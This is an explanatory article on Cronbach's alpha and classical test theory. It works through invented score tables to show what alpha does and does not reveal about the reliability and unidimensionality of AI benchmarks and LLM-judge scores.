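# Cronbach's alpha: estimating the reliability of a test, and whether it can show that an AI benchmark measures one ability

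## True scores, errors and what reliability means

Cronbach's alpha is a statistic that estimates the reliability of the total scores on a test, which is roughly how much of the difference between test takers would remain if they could all take the test again. It needs only one sitting of one test, which probably explains much of its popularity. The psychologist Lee Cronbach named it in a 1951 paper, and Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Part II*, counted 51,327 citations of that paper on Google Scholar. Most of its users work in psychology and education, but people who evaluate AI models have recently started using it too.

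An AI benchmark is an ordinary test, with a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring each one. Suppose one model gets 74 of 100 questions right and another gets 71. Someone choosing between them would want to know how much of such differences is stable and how much is luck that would change on another run. They would also want to know whether the score measures one ability, such as reasoning, or a blend of several. Alpha gives information about how stable the differences are. It isn't evidence that the questions measure one ability, though many people read it that way.

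### The score table

The raw material is a score table. It has one row for each test taker (a person or an AI model) and one column for each item (a scored question or task). Here is an invented one, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Model C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
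| Model D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. To calculate it, we square each score's distance from the average, then average the squares. The totals here average 2, so their variance is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/5 = 2. (Statistical software usually divides by one less than the number of test takers, which doesn't affect the argument.) The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 1.4 points here.

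Covariance applies the same idea to two columns. For each test taker, we multiply the difference from the average on one item by the difference from the average on the other, then average the products. Items 1 and 4 have a covariance of 0.16, because the models that solve one mostly solve the other. Items 2 and 3 have a covariance of −0.04, because the models that solve one are slightly less likely to solve the other. Dividing a covariance by the product of the two items' standard deviations gives the correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1. The correlation is 0.67 for items 1 and 4 and −0.17 for items 2 and 3.

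Most of what follows rests on one rule about sums:

var(A + B) = var(A) + var(B) + 2 × cov(A, B)

If two quantities have no covariance, their variances simply add.

### True score and error

Classical test theory, the framework behind alpha, starts from the equation

X = T + E

where X is the observed score, T the true score and E the measurement error. So far this is empty. Nobody observes T or E, and any number is the sum of two others in endlessly many ways. The content comes from the definition of T. In the standard version, which Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick set out in their 1968 textbook *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores*, T is the test taker's expected score over imagined independent repetitions of the same test: the value on which the average would settle if the repetitions went on forever.

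The repetitions have to be imaginary because people learn, remember and get tired. To get around this, Lord and Novick borrowed a thought experiment in which someone asks Mr. Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, washes his brain and asks him again, many times over. Mr. Brown is undecided, so his answers vary, and the proportion of favourable answers is his true score on the question. In *Functional Thought Experiments*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002) point out that this thought experiment is part of the theory rather than an argument for it, since without it the probabilities would have nothing to refer to.

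T is therefore only an average of scores, and its definition does not make it an amount of ability inside the test taker. Lord and Novick called that idea the "platonic" notion of a true score and distinguished it from their own. Brennan (2004), in *Some Perspectives on Inconsistencies Among Measurement Models*, complains that public statements about true scores often revert to the platonic notion.

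The definition does a surprising amount of work. Take a single test taker. The error is X − T, and the average of X over the repetitions is T, so the average error is T − T = 0. Now take a whole group and ask whether errors covary with true scores. For any one test taker, T stays constant across the repetitions while E averages to zero, so the product of T's distance from the group average and E also averages to zero. That holds for every test taker, hence for the group. So cov(T, E) = 0, and the rule about sums gives

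var(X) = var(T) + var(E)

In *The Axioms and Principal Results of Classical Test Theory*, Novick (1965) showed that the zero covariance between true scores and errors follows from how they are defined, assuming little more than that observed scores vary and have a finite variance. Textbooks sometimes list it as a separate assumption.

Some people's errors can be larger than others'. In *A Guide to Reliability*, Briggs simulates two students taking a ten-item vocabulary test. Derek has a true score of 3.3, and his observed scores have a standard deviation of 2. Ben has a true score of 7.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Both students' errors average zero. For a group, var(E) is the average of the members' individual error variances.

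A true score does not have to be correct either. If a faulty answer key lowers every model's score by two points on every run, each true score is two points lower and the variances do not change. Revelle and Condon (2014) warn in *Reliability* that any systematic bias in the observations becomes part of their mean, which is the true score. A bias that affects only some test takers is arguably worse. If a scoring script cannot read one model's answer format and marks its answers wrong every time, the lost points create a stable difference between that model and the others, which counts as true-score variance.

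A "repetition" of a test can be defined in more than one way. Briggs, unlike Lord and Novick, lets each imagined repetition draw a fresh set of items from a large pool. Under this definition, a student who happens to have met one of the vocabulary words in a novel over the summer has had good luck, which counts as error. If the items stay fixed, the same knowledge helps on every repetition and belongs to the true score. Neither definition is wrong, but they lead to different reliabilities. Brennan argues that investigators partly decide what counts as error, often without noticing, and that the standard coefficients "are not different estimates of the same quantity". Cronbach took years to work this out. In 1957 he planned to spend a few weeks outlining the reliability section of a handbook, because he thought the subject was well understood. The resulting book, published in 1972, covered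 only reliability.

### Parallel tests and the reliability coefficient

Reliability is the share of observed-score variance that is true-score variance:

reliability = var(T) / var(X)

Suppose that the true scores of a group of models on a 100-item benchmark have a variance of 80 and the errors a variance of 20. The observed scores then have a variance of 100, of which true scores account for four fifths, so the reliability is 0.80. The typical error in each score is the square root of 20, about 4.5 points, which is larger than the gap between two models that score 74 and 71. A reliability of 0.80 is good for the group as a whole, but the benchmark still can't dependably rank two models with scores this close.

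A real analyst sees only the sum of 100 and can't tell from one set of total scores whether it is, say, 80 + 20 or 50 + 50. Charles Spearman's solution, in 1904, was to use two tests.

Two tests are parallel when every test taker has the same true score on both and the observed scores have the same variance on both. Write the scores as X = T + E and X′ = T + E′. Their covariance has four parts:

cov(X, X′) = var(T) + cov(T, E′) + cov(E, T) + cov(E, E′)

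The two middle terms are zero by the argument above, since T is the true score on both tests. If the errors on one test also have nothing to do with the errors on the other, the last term is zero and only var(T) remains. To turn the covariance into a correlation, divide by the product of the two standard deviations. These are equal, so the product is just var(X), and

corr(X, X′) = var(T) / var(X)

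The correlation between observed scores on the two tests thus equals a ratio of variances that cannot be observed directly. In the worked example, both tests have a standard deviation of 10 and their covariance is 80, so the correlation is 80/(10 × 10) = 0.80. The correlation between observed and true scores is higher, at √0.80 or about 0.89, because true scores contain no error.

The assumption that cov(E, E′) = 0 needs scrutiny. In *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, Traub calls the independence of errors across measures "a crucial assumption", whereas errors have zero covariance with true scores by construction. The assumption was challenged early. Spearman wanted reliabilities so that he could correct other correlations for measurement error, which pulls them towards zero. Karl Pearson had reported a correlation of about 0.5 between brothers on mental traits, and Spearman's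 correction raised it to about 0.8. Pearson was furious and called the formula "clearly wrong" because it could produce correlations above one. William Brown made what seems a better objection, that errors on different measurements may be linked. Spearman agreed that they may be, for instance when somebody is ill while taking both tests, and replied that the investigator should then design a better experiment. That advice is reasonable, but in giving it Spearman concedes that the equation holds only for data from a good design.

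The requirement that two tests have equal true scores is also strong, and no correlation can confirm that they meet it. Truman Kelley wrote in 1942 that a correlation is an observed fact, but that calling it a reliability adds the investigator's belief about the two tests.

### Why a test has no reliability of its own

Reliability depends on the test takers as well as the test, because its definition includes var(T), the spread of true scores among a particular group. The common phrase "this test has a reliability of 0.8" is convenient but leaves that group out. If the benchmark from the worked case is given to a different set of models, all close in ability, the true-score variance might be only 5. With the same items and the same error variance of 20, the reliability would then be 5/25 = 0.20.

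*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) studied an AI model that graded short answers against ten-point checklists. Here, each answer counts as a test taker and each checklist point as an item. In simulations, Zhu held the judge's error rate at 4.72% and changed only how widely the answers differed. KR-20, which is alpha for items scored right or wrong, ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

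*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) interprets a reliability of 0.7 as meaning that 70% of the variance reflects true differences in quality and 30% is measurement error, which matches the definition. The paper also takes a low value as a sign that a model lacks the basic capability to serve as a judge. That doesn't follow, because a careful judge scoring nearly identical answers would get a low value too.

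### Four ideas that people run together

Reliability, internal consistency, unidimensionality and validity are different properties, and a good deal of confusion about alpha comes from treating them as one.

Reliability is the degree to which scores would repeat if the same people were tested again, while internal consistency is how strongly the items covary within a single sitting. Sijtsma and Pfadt illustrate the difference with a deliberately silly test that adds up a person's shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar level. If the same adults were measured again, each person's total would be much the same, so the reliability is close to 1. The three measures are almost unrelated, so the internal consistency is close to zero.

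Items are unidimensional when one common factor, an unobserved variable on which they all depend, explains all the covariances between them. Unidimensionality therefore depends on the pattern of the covariances and cannot be determined from their average size. In a benchmark that is half arithmetic and half French grammar, items may covary strongly within each half but only weakly across the halves. The average covariance could still be fairly high, even though the benchmark measures two abilities.

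Validity is whether the scores support the interpretation that somebody gives them. Even a unidimensional test can lack it. If every item on a "reasoning" benchmark mainly rewards recall of solutions that were in the training data, one factor may explain the scores very well, but that factor is recall rather than reasoning. *Delimiting coefficient alpha from internal consistency and unidimensionality* (2015) argues that internal consistency and unidimensionality are matters of validity, because they concern what a test measures. On this view, they are worth requiring only when the theory of the attribute implies that the items should be related to one another. That seems right, and it means that whoever names the benchmark has to describe the ability it is supposed to measure.

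Reliability does limit one kind of evidence for validity, the correlation between a test and some outside criterion, which cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability. High reliability allows a high correlation but does not ensure one. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which concerns psychological research on language models, gives the example of a personality inventory with a reliability of 0.40, whose correlation with even a perfectly measured criterion can reach only √0.40, about 0.63. Because 0.63 is more than 0.40, the common saying that no measure can be more valid than it is reliable is not literally true.

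### One test and one sitting

All of this is hard to apply because parallel tests are seldom available. Writing one good set of items takes a lot of work, and writing another that gives every test taker the same true score is harder still.

Test theorists distrusted early on the idea of estimating reliability by giving the same test twice. Kelley objected in 1923 that test takers carry memories, and with them errors, from one sitting to the next. Frederic Kuder and Marion Richardson added in 1937 that waiting longer between sittings doesn't help, because some people's abilities grow faster than others'.

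Another substitute is to split one test in half, correlate the halves and correct for their shorter length. Spearman and Brown published the correction in 1910. But a ten-item test can be halved in 126 ways and a twenty-item test in 92,378, and different splits can give quite different estimates. Kuder and Richardson wanted a single estimate that used all the item scores, and Cronbach's alpha generalizes their formula. It uses the covariances between item scores from one administration of the test.

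Data from a single sitting can't show how scores would change on another occasion. Brennan's rule is that a reliability coefficient will probably be too high if a condition that should vary across the intended repetitions stays fixed in the data.

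## How alpha is computed from the covariances between items

Spearman needed two parallel tests because their covariance contains true-score variance and no error. Alpha is based on the same reasoning but needs only one test, because it treats each item as a very short test.

### What two items have in common

A test taker's score on item i is Xᵢ = Tᵢ + Eᵢ, where Tᵢ is the average score on that item over the imagined repetitions and Eᵢ is the error. (For an item scored right or wrong, Tᵢ is the probability of a right answer.) As with two tests, the covariance between two items equals cov(Tᵢ, Tⱼ) if their errors are independent. This is again an assumption and can be false. If it holds, lucky guesses can't explain why models that solve one item also tend to solve another, because luck on one item is unrelated to luck on the other.

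By the rule about sums, the variance of the total of k items is the sum of the k item variances plus all the covariances, with each pair counted twice, which makes k(k − 1) covariances. The true-score variance of the total has the same structure, with T in place of X. An analyst already knows most of its terms, since the covariances between observed item scores equal the covariances between true ones. The k true-score variances of the single items remain unknown, because each observed item variance combines var(Tᵢ) with var(Eᵢ), and one sitting gives no way to separate them.

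Alpha fills this gap with a guess: that the true-score variance of an item is, on average, equal to the mean covariance between items. The estimated true-score variance of the total is then k(k − 1) mean covariances plus k more, or k² in all, so

alpha = k² × (mean inter-item covariance) / var(X)

For many tests the guess is somewhat low, and alpha then falls below the reliability.

Textbooks and software usually print a different version, which avoids calculating any covariances. The covariances must add up to whatever part of var(X) the item variances leave over, and substituting this gives

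alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of item variances / var(X))

This version of the formula subtracts the item variances, which include true-score variance as well as error. The factor k/(k − 1) restores the true-score variance that the subtraction removes.

### Six models and four items

Here is another invented score table, small enough to work through by hand:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Total |
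|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Model D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Model E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a proportion p of the test takers solve an item, the item's variance is p(1 − p). Five of the six models solve item 1, so its variance is 5/6 × 1/6 = 5/36. The other three items have variances of 9/36, 9/36 and 8/36, and the four add up to 31/36. The totals average 13/6 and have a variance of 65/36. Therefore

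alpha = 4/3 × (1 − 31/65) = 0.70

Since every item here is right or wrong, this is also KR-20, the twentieth formula in Kuder and Richardson's 1937 paper:

KR-20 = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of p(1 − p) / var(X))

The covariances lead to the same answer and make the guess visible. In 36ths, they are:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Item 2 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
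| Item 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Item 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

The sixteen entries in the covariance matrix add up to 65. The item variances lie on the diagonal, and the twelve covariances off the diagonal add up to 34, an average of 2.83. Replacing each variance with 2.83 changes the total to 45.3, and dividing that by 65 gives an alpha of 0.70.

Alpha is the same whether the variances are calculated with a divisor of N or N − 1, as long as they all use the same one. A spreadsheet calculation can easily mix the two, because p(1 − p) is a variance with divisor N, while many programs use N − 1 for the variance of the totals. Mixing them in this table gives 0.80 instead of 0.70. The difference would be negligible with thousands of test takers, but evaluations of AI models often have a few dozen.

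There is also a standardized alpha, which replaces covariances with correlations:

standardized alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the mean correlation between items. This is the alpha we would get after rescaling every item to a standard deviation of 1. It equals ordinary alpha when the items all have the same variance. In the six-model table r is 0.375, so standardized alpha is 0.706, against 0.697 for the ordinary kind.

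The difference can be much larger when items have different scales, such as when a benchmark adds one coding task worth up to 100 points to a set of one-point puzzles. Cortina (1993), in *What Is Coefficient Alpha?*, sensibly recommends using the standardized version only if the test score is itself a sum of standardized item scores. If the score is a plain sum, the coding task largely determines it, and the reliability estimate should reflect that. Cortina also writes that ordinary alpha is smaller than standardized alpha to the extent that the items' standard deviations differ. This is usually true, but not always. For example, if two items with a standard deviation of 2 correlate at 0.8, and a third with a standard deviation of 1 correlates with neither, ordinary alpha is 0.62 and standardized alpha is 0.52. Ordinary alpha is higher here because the two correlated items also contribute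 most of the variance in the total score.

### The trouble with splitting a test in half

Kuder and Richardson were trying to escape from the arbitrariness of split halves, and the six-model table shows on a small scale what bothered them. There are three ways to divide four items into pairs. For each one, we can estimate the reliability of the whole test as

4 × cov(half A, half B) / var(X)

a formula that goes back to work by Flanagan and Rulon in the late 1930s. Items 1 and 2 against items 3 and 4 give 0.86. Items 1 and 3 against 2 and 4 give 0.49. Items 1 and 4 against 2 and 3 give 0.74. One analyst could report a good test and another a poor one, from the same data and with the same formula.

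The average of the three is 0.70, which is alpha. Cronbach (1951), in *Coefficient Alpha and the Internal Structure of Tests*, proved that the average over all splits always equals alpha when the halves contain equal numbers of items. For any item, k/2 of the other k − 1 items must be in the opposite half. So any given pair of items is separated in a fraction (k/2)/(k − 1) of all splits, which for four items is two out of three. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the average covariance between halves is k²/4 times the mean inter-item covariance. Multiplying this by 4 and dividing by var(X) gives the mean-covariance form of alpha.

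Alpha is the average of all split-half reliabilities only if they are calculated with the Flanagan-Rulon formula, a condition people often leave out. The older Spearman-Brown correction estimates the reliability of the full test as 2r/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between the halves. It assumes that the two halves have equal standard deviations, and when they don't, it gives a higher value than the Flanagan-Rulon formula. For the three splits above it gives 0.86, 0.50 and 0.75, which average 0.702, compared with an alpha of 0.697.

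The discrepancy is usually small. Cronbach calculated that the Spearman-Brown figure is at most half a percent too high if one half's standard deviation is 1.1 times the other's, and 4 to 8 percent too high if it is 1.5 times. Cortina gives the condition for agreement as equal standard deviations among the items, but that isn't quite enough, because two halves made of equally variable items can still have different standard deviations if the items in one half covary more strongly. *Coefficient Alpha and the Reliability of Composite Measurements* (1966) also warns that the slogan is true only under the condition Cronbach assumed in his derivation.

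Cronbach tested how much the choice of split mattered on real tests. He computed the coefficient for all 126 splits of a ten-item morale scale, using the answers of 200 teachers and school administrators. The coefficients ran from 0.609 to 0.797, with a mean of 0.715. For a 60-item test of mechanical reasoning, fifteen random splits gave coefficients from 0.779 to 0.860, and alpha was 0.811. Carefully matched halves, with items of similar difficulty and content on each side, averaged at most 0.01 above alpha on the mechanical test and about 0.02 above it on the morale scale, a smaller improvement over random splits than he had expected.

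Cronbach concluded that the choice of split mattered less than the choice of people, since testing another sample of 200 would typically change a coefficient at least as much as using another split. The old complaint about split halves therefore seems somewhat exaggerated for tests like these. Cronbach acknowledged that Brownell had earlier found larger variation in tests with lower reliabilities.

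### How the coefficient got its name

The formula was already known before 1951. Cyril Hoyt had derived it in 1941 from the analysis of variance, a method for dividing variation among its sources, though he drew attention only to items scored right or wrong. Louis Guttman derived an equivalent formula in 1945 using inequalities. Each derivation had its own assumptions, and some of these writers criticized the others' assumptions. Cronbach complained that this had obscured what the formula meant. Kuder and Richardson's original assumptions were much stricter than necessary, so the formula seemed to apply only to a few unusual tests.

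Cronbach instead took the formula as given and asked what it measured. Besides the result on split halves, he showed that alpha estimates the correlation between two tests made of items drawn at random from one large pool of similar items. This interpretation suits a benchmark quite well, because few people care about a model's score on 200 particular physics questions for its own sake. They care about it as a sample of how the model would do on similar questions, since there are, in Cronbach's phrase, "plenty more where these came from". Under this interpretation, knowledge specific to one item counts as error, as it does when each imagined repetition of a test draws new items.

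Cronbach chose the name alpha partly because he thought "Kuder-Richardson Formula 20" was an awkward label for something he expected people to use often. He also planned five companion coefficients, beta and so on, for properties such as the stability of scores over time, but he never published them. He later said the paper was famous mostly because he had given a brand name to a commonplace coefficient. That seems too modest, given how much of the paper is about interpretation.

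### Why longer tests have higher alphas

Join n parallel tests end to end and add up the scores. Each test taker's true score becomes n times as large, so the true-score variance grows by a factor of n². The errors are independent of one another, so their variances simply add, and error variance grows only by a factor of n. If the original test has reliability ρ, the long test therefore has

reliability = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

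This is the general Spearman-Brown formula, and the split-half correction is the case n = 2. Standardized alpha has the same form, with the mean correlation between items as the reliability of a one-item test and the number of items, k, in place of n.

For the six-model table, the formula predicts that going from 4 items to 40 of the same kind would raise alpha from 0.70 to 6.97/7.28, or about 0.96. The gains shrink quickly as items are added. Going from 4 items to 16 would raise alpha to 0.90, but reaching 0.99 would take about 170 items.

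The formula also works backwards, from an alpha to the mean correlation behind it. Cortina uses this to compare two tests that both have an alpha of 0.80. With 3 items, the mean correlation has to be 0.57. With 10 items, a mean correlation of about 0.28 is enough. Benchmarks are often much longer than the questionnaires Cortina had in mind, so it is worth carrying the calculation further:

| Number of items | Mean correlation for alpha = 0.70 | Mean correlation for alpha = 0.80 |
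|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.023 | 0.038 |
| 1,000 | 0.0023 | 0.0040 |

(The exact value for 10 items and an alpha of 0.80 is 0.286, which Cortina gives as 0.28.)

If two questions have a correlation of only 0.038, knowing that a model solved one barely helps predict whether it solved the other. Yet the total score on a hundred such questions has an alpha of 0.80. Alpha still works as an estimate of reliability here, because the total on a long test really is more stable, just as the average of many noisy thermometer readings is more stable than one reading. Cortina likewise points out that an alpha of 0.80 implies the same proportion of error variance whatever the number of items. But alpha is a poor way to judge the items themselves, because much of its value may come from how many there are.

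Cronbach saw the difficulty and observed that a gallon of homogenized milk is no more homogeneous than a quart. For anyone who wanted an index of how closely the items hang together, he proposed running the Spearman-Brown formula down to a single item:

mean correlation = alpha / (k − (k − 1) × alpha)

This gives 0.37 for both the four items and the 40-item version. Cronbach did not think a low value mattered much as long as alpha was high.

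All of this assumes that each new item has its own independent error. Suppose somebody lengthens the four-item benchmark by adding a second copy of each column. The copies add no information and every total doubles, but alpha rises from 0.70 to 0.87. That is higher than the 0.82 that the Spearman-Brown formula predicts for eight items with independent errors. Near-duplicate questions in a benchmark also inflate alpha, though by less.

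### Values below zero and short of one

Reliability is a share of variance, so it lies between 0 and 1. Alpha estimates it from the covariances between items, which can be negative. If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total scores equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is zero. If the covariances add up to less than zero, the variance of the total scores is smaller than the sum of the item variances, and alpha is negative, with no lower limit.

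When alpha is negative, the most likely cause is a scoring mistake. Reversing only the scores on item 2 in the six-model table, so that 1 means wrong, lowers the variance of the totals from 65/36 to 17/36. The item variances still add up to 31/36, so alpha becomes 4/3 × (1 − 31/17) = −1.10. This could easily happen in a safety evaluation where 1 means "refused" on some items and "complied" on others.

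Negative covariances can also be genuine. A model that refuses nearly every request will pass the items that call for a refusal and fail the ones that call for help, while a more compliant model will do the reverse, so scores on the two kinds of item will covary negatively. *Coefficient Alpha* (2006), an article in the *SA Journal of Industrial Psychology*, recommends studying how many dimensions the items have before calculating alpha, partly because this can warn of a negative value. A negative alpha means that the guess about the items' true-score variances was badly wrong, so the analyst should re-examine the items rather than treat the value as an estimate of "very low reliability".

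Right-or-wrong items of unequal difficulty can't reach an alpha of exactly 1. In the six-model table, every model that solves item 4 also solves item 1, so the two items never rank a pair of models in opposite orders. Their correlation is still only 0.32, because five models solve item 1 and two solve item 4. The psychologist Jane Loevinger considered this a serious fault in such coefficients. Cronbach replied that it hardly matters in practice. For five error-free items with pass rates from 50 to 89 percent, the highest possible alpha is 0.86, but with twenty items at the same levels it is 0.98.

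Items that every model solves lower alpha. If we add a fifth item to the table and all six models get it right, the differences between the totals don't change, and neither does the reliability of the totals. But k/(k − 1) falls from 4/3 to 5/4, so alpha drops to 0.65. A few such items make little difference on a long benchmark.

### The 0.70 rule

Researchers commonly call an alpha of 0.70 or more "acceptable", and many cite Jum Nunnally's 1978 textbook *Psychometric Theory*. Lance, Butts and Michels (2006), in *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, checked what Nunnally had written. He said that a reliability of 0.70 was enough in the early stages of research, when working with modest instruments saves time and energy. He recommended 0.80 for basic research, and at least 0.90, preferably 0.95, where important decisions depend on an individual's score. The passage mentions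 only reliability, not alpha. In the 1967 edition, he had set the figure for early research at 0.60 or 0.50.

Lance and colleagues also looked at 90 citations of Nunnally's 1978 book in eleven journals between 2000 and 2004. Forty were for the 0.70 cutoff, but only four of those concerned early research or the development of a new scale. By Nunnally's standard, most of the other papers would have needed a reliability of at least 0.80.

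Even a faithful citation would not make 0.70 a good general standard, because the reliability a test needs depends on how its scores will be used. Cortina notes that the Scholastic Aptitude Test, an American college admissions test, is reliable enough to tell a score of 750 from one of 450, but not from one of 749. The same is true of benchmarks, as the models that scored 74 and 71 illustrated. Long benchmarks also pass 0.70 easily because alpha rises with length. With 100 items, a mean correlation of 0.023 between items is enough.

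A fixed threshold also gives researchers a reason to aim for it. In *An Aberrant Abundance of Cronbach's Alpha Values at .70*, Hussey, Alsalti and colleagues (2025) collected reported alphas from three very large sets of psychology data and found more values at 0.70 than justifiable measurement practices could explain. The possible causes they name include publication bias and what they call α-hacking, in which researchers adjust a measure to suit the data they already have.

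Adjusting a test to raise its alpha is easy and need not be dishonest. Many statistics programs list what alpha would be if each item in turn were removed. In the six-model table, dropping item 3 raises alpha from 0.70 to 0.75, even though the test becomes shorter, because item 3 has zero covariance with item 4. With only six models, that zero could well be due to chance, and in a different set of six, the three remaining items might have no higher an alpha than the original four.

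## When alpha equals reliability, and when it falls short or overshoots

Alpha is based on the assumption that the items' average true-score variance equals the average covariance between them. If the measurement errors on different items are uncorrelated, the average covariance can be lower than the average true-score variance but never higher, so alpha can't exceed the reliability. Melvin Novick and Charles Lewis derived this result in *Coefficient Alpha and the Reliability of Composite Measurements*, following an approach of Guttman's, and worked out exactly when alpha equals the reliability.

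### Why the guess is never too high

The proof is short. Like the version in Real Statistics' *Cronbach’s Alpha Proof*, it starts from the difference between a test taker's true scores on two items. The variance of that difference can't be negative, so

var(Tᵢ − Tⱼ) = var(Tᵢ) + var(Tⱼ) − 2 × cov(Tᵢ, Tⱼ) ≥ 0

The covariance between two items' true scores is therefore at most the average of their two true-score variances. Each item belongs to the same number of pairs, so averaging over all pairs gives

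mean covariance between true scores ≤ mean true-score variance of the items

This is the first step that assumes uncorrelated errors. Under that assumption, the observed covariances between items equal the covariances between their true scores. An analyst who uses the mean of these covariances in place of the items' unknown true-score variances may therefore underestimate the true-score variance of the total, but cannot overestimate it.

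A little more algebra gives the size of the shortfall:

reliability − alpha = (sum of var(Tᵢ − Tⱼ) over all pairs) / ((k − 1) × var(X))

This is zero only if every variance in the sum is zero, which means that the gap between the true scores on any two items must be the same for every test taker. Psychometricians call this condition essential tau-equivalence, after the Greek letter for the true score.

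### Parallel, essentially tau-equivalent and congeneric items

Essential tau-equivalence is the middle one of three conditions, which Lewis (2018), in *An Introduction to Classical Test Theory and Reliability*, defines for whole tests and Sijtsma and Pfadt for items:

| Kind of items | True scores on items i and j | Error variances | Covariances between items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | Tᵢ = Tⱼ | Equal | All equal |
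| Essentially tau-equivalent | Tᵢ = Tⱼ + constant | May differ | All equal |
| Congeneric | Tᵢ = a × Tⱼ + constant | May differ | May differ |

Parallel items are interchangeable. Essentially tau-equivalent items may differ in difficulty and noise, but a given increase in ability raises the expected score on all of them by the same amount. With congeneric items, the expected score can rise more on some items than on others, so their loadings on the common factor can differ. When the loadings differ, alpha is lower than the reliability.

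Right-or-wrong items of unequal difficulty will hardly ever be essentially tau-equivalent. A very weak model has almost no chance of solving either an easy question or a hard one, and a very strong model nearly always solves both. A model in between might solve the easy one 80% of the time and the hard one 30% of the time. The gap between the two true scores is near zero for some models and 0.5 for others. Sijtsma and Pfadt write that items with different pass rates fail the condition by definition, which is slightly too strong. In an unusual benchmark, the models' chances could run from 0.4 to 0.8 on one item and from 0.2 to 0.6 on another, with the same gap of 0.2 for every model.

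### What the assumptions are for

Critics of alpha often list more assumptions than it needs to be a lower bound on reliability. *Thanks Coefficient Alpha, We'll Take It From Here* (McNeish, 2017) names four: tau-equivalence, continuous and normally distributed item scores, uncorrelated errors, and unidimensionality. The lower bound needs only uncorrelated errors. Its proof allows any number of factors and doesn't assume a particular distribution of scores.

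For alpha to equal reliability, all the items must also share a single true score, apart from additive constants, and have equal loadings on it. Unidimensionality is part of this condition, not a separate assumption.

McNeish includes continuous scores because right-or-wrong scoring weakens covariances. If each answer reflects an underlying continuous variable, those variables covary more strongly than the right-or-wrong scores do. Analysts can estimate this stronger association and calculate alpha from it, but the result is not the reliability of the number of right answers. If a benchmark reports that number, its users want to know how reliable it is, so alpha should be calculated from the ordinary covariances.

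### Unequal loadings

To see how much alpha loses when loadings differ, take four items that depend on one common factor, with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3. Give the factor and each item a variance of 1. The covariance between two items is then the product of their loadings, for instance 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for items 1 and 2. The six products add up to 2.03. Counting each pair twice, the variance of the total is 4 + 4.06 = 8.06, and

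alpha = 4/3 × 4.06/8.06 = 0.67

The common factor contributes a variance of 2.4² = 5.76 to the total, the square of the summed loadings. If everything else counts as error, the reliability is 5.76/8.06 = 0.71. Alpha is lower than this because the average covariance, 0.338, is smaller than the average squared loading, 0.425. If all four loadings were 0.6, keeping the sum at 2.4, alpha and the reliability would both be 0.69.

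A shortfall of 0.04 is modest given how unequal these loadings are, and it shrinks as the test gets longer. With forty items, ten at each of the four loadings, alpha is 0.957 and the reliability is 0.962. McNeish cites a simulation by Green and Yang in which alpha was as much as 20% too low, so that a reliability of 0.70 would be estimated in the mid-0.50s. He adds that the problem is worst on scales with fewer than ten items. On a benchmark with hundreds of questions, unequal loadings alone are unlikely to put alpha far below the reliability.

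### Stable differences that the items don't share

The calculation above counted all variance outside the common factor as error, but some of it may be stable. For example, a model may know the answer to one obscure question and get it right every time, without being any better at the other questions. Suppose that half of the remaining variance in the four items, which totals 2.30, is of this kind. The share of variance that would repeat if the same items were given again is then (5.76 + 1.15)/8.06 = 0.86, while alpha is still 0.67.

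The psychometrician Peter Bentler, whose argument Sijtsma and Pfadt retrace, showed that alpha is at most the common factor's share of the variance, which is at most the share that would repeat. This ordering holds if the item-specific parts are uncorrelated with one another and with everything else.

Sijtsma and Pfadt's sum of shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar is an extreme example of this. If each measure is rescaled to a variance of 1, the three are uncorrelated, and 2% of the variance in each is error, then the total has a variance of 3, of which 2.94 is true-score variance. Its reliability is therefore 0.98. But the item variances also add up to 3, so alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 3/3) = 0.

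A low alpha therefore doesn't prove that scores are unstable. The example also shows that equal covariances don't guarantee that alpha equals the reliability, because item-specific true scores don't affect the covariances between items. All three covariances here are equal, at zero, but the true scores are unrelated. An analyst who finds unequal covariances in a large sample can still conclude that alpha is too low.

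### Questions about the same passage

Alpha can also overestimate reliability when items share something besides the common factor. Reading tests are the standard example, because several of their questions are often about the same passage.

Take four items with a variance of 1 and a loading of 0.5 each on a common factor, reading ability. Every covariance is 0.25 and the total has a variance of 4 + 12 × 0.25 = 7. Alpha and the common factor's share are both 4/7, or 0.57. Now suppose that items 1 and 2 are about one passage and items 3 and 4 about another, and that this adds 0.30 to the covariance within each pair. The variance of the total rises to 8.2. Reading ability still contributes 4, so its share falls to 0.49. But alpha rises:

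alpha = 4/3 × (1 − 4/8.2) = 0.68

The excess comes from two of the three split-half coefficients that alpha averages. The split that keeps questions about the same passage in the same half gives a coefficient of 0.49. The other two splits put those questions in opposite halves, where the effect of the passage looks like agreement between the halves, and both give 0.78. *Do the Redundant and Locally Dependent Items of the LS/CMI Contribute*, a study of an instrument for predicting reoffending, explains the inflation in the same way.

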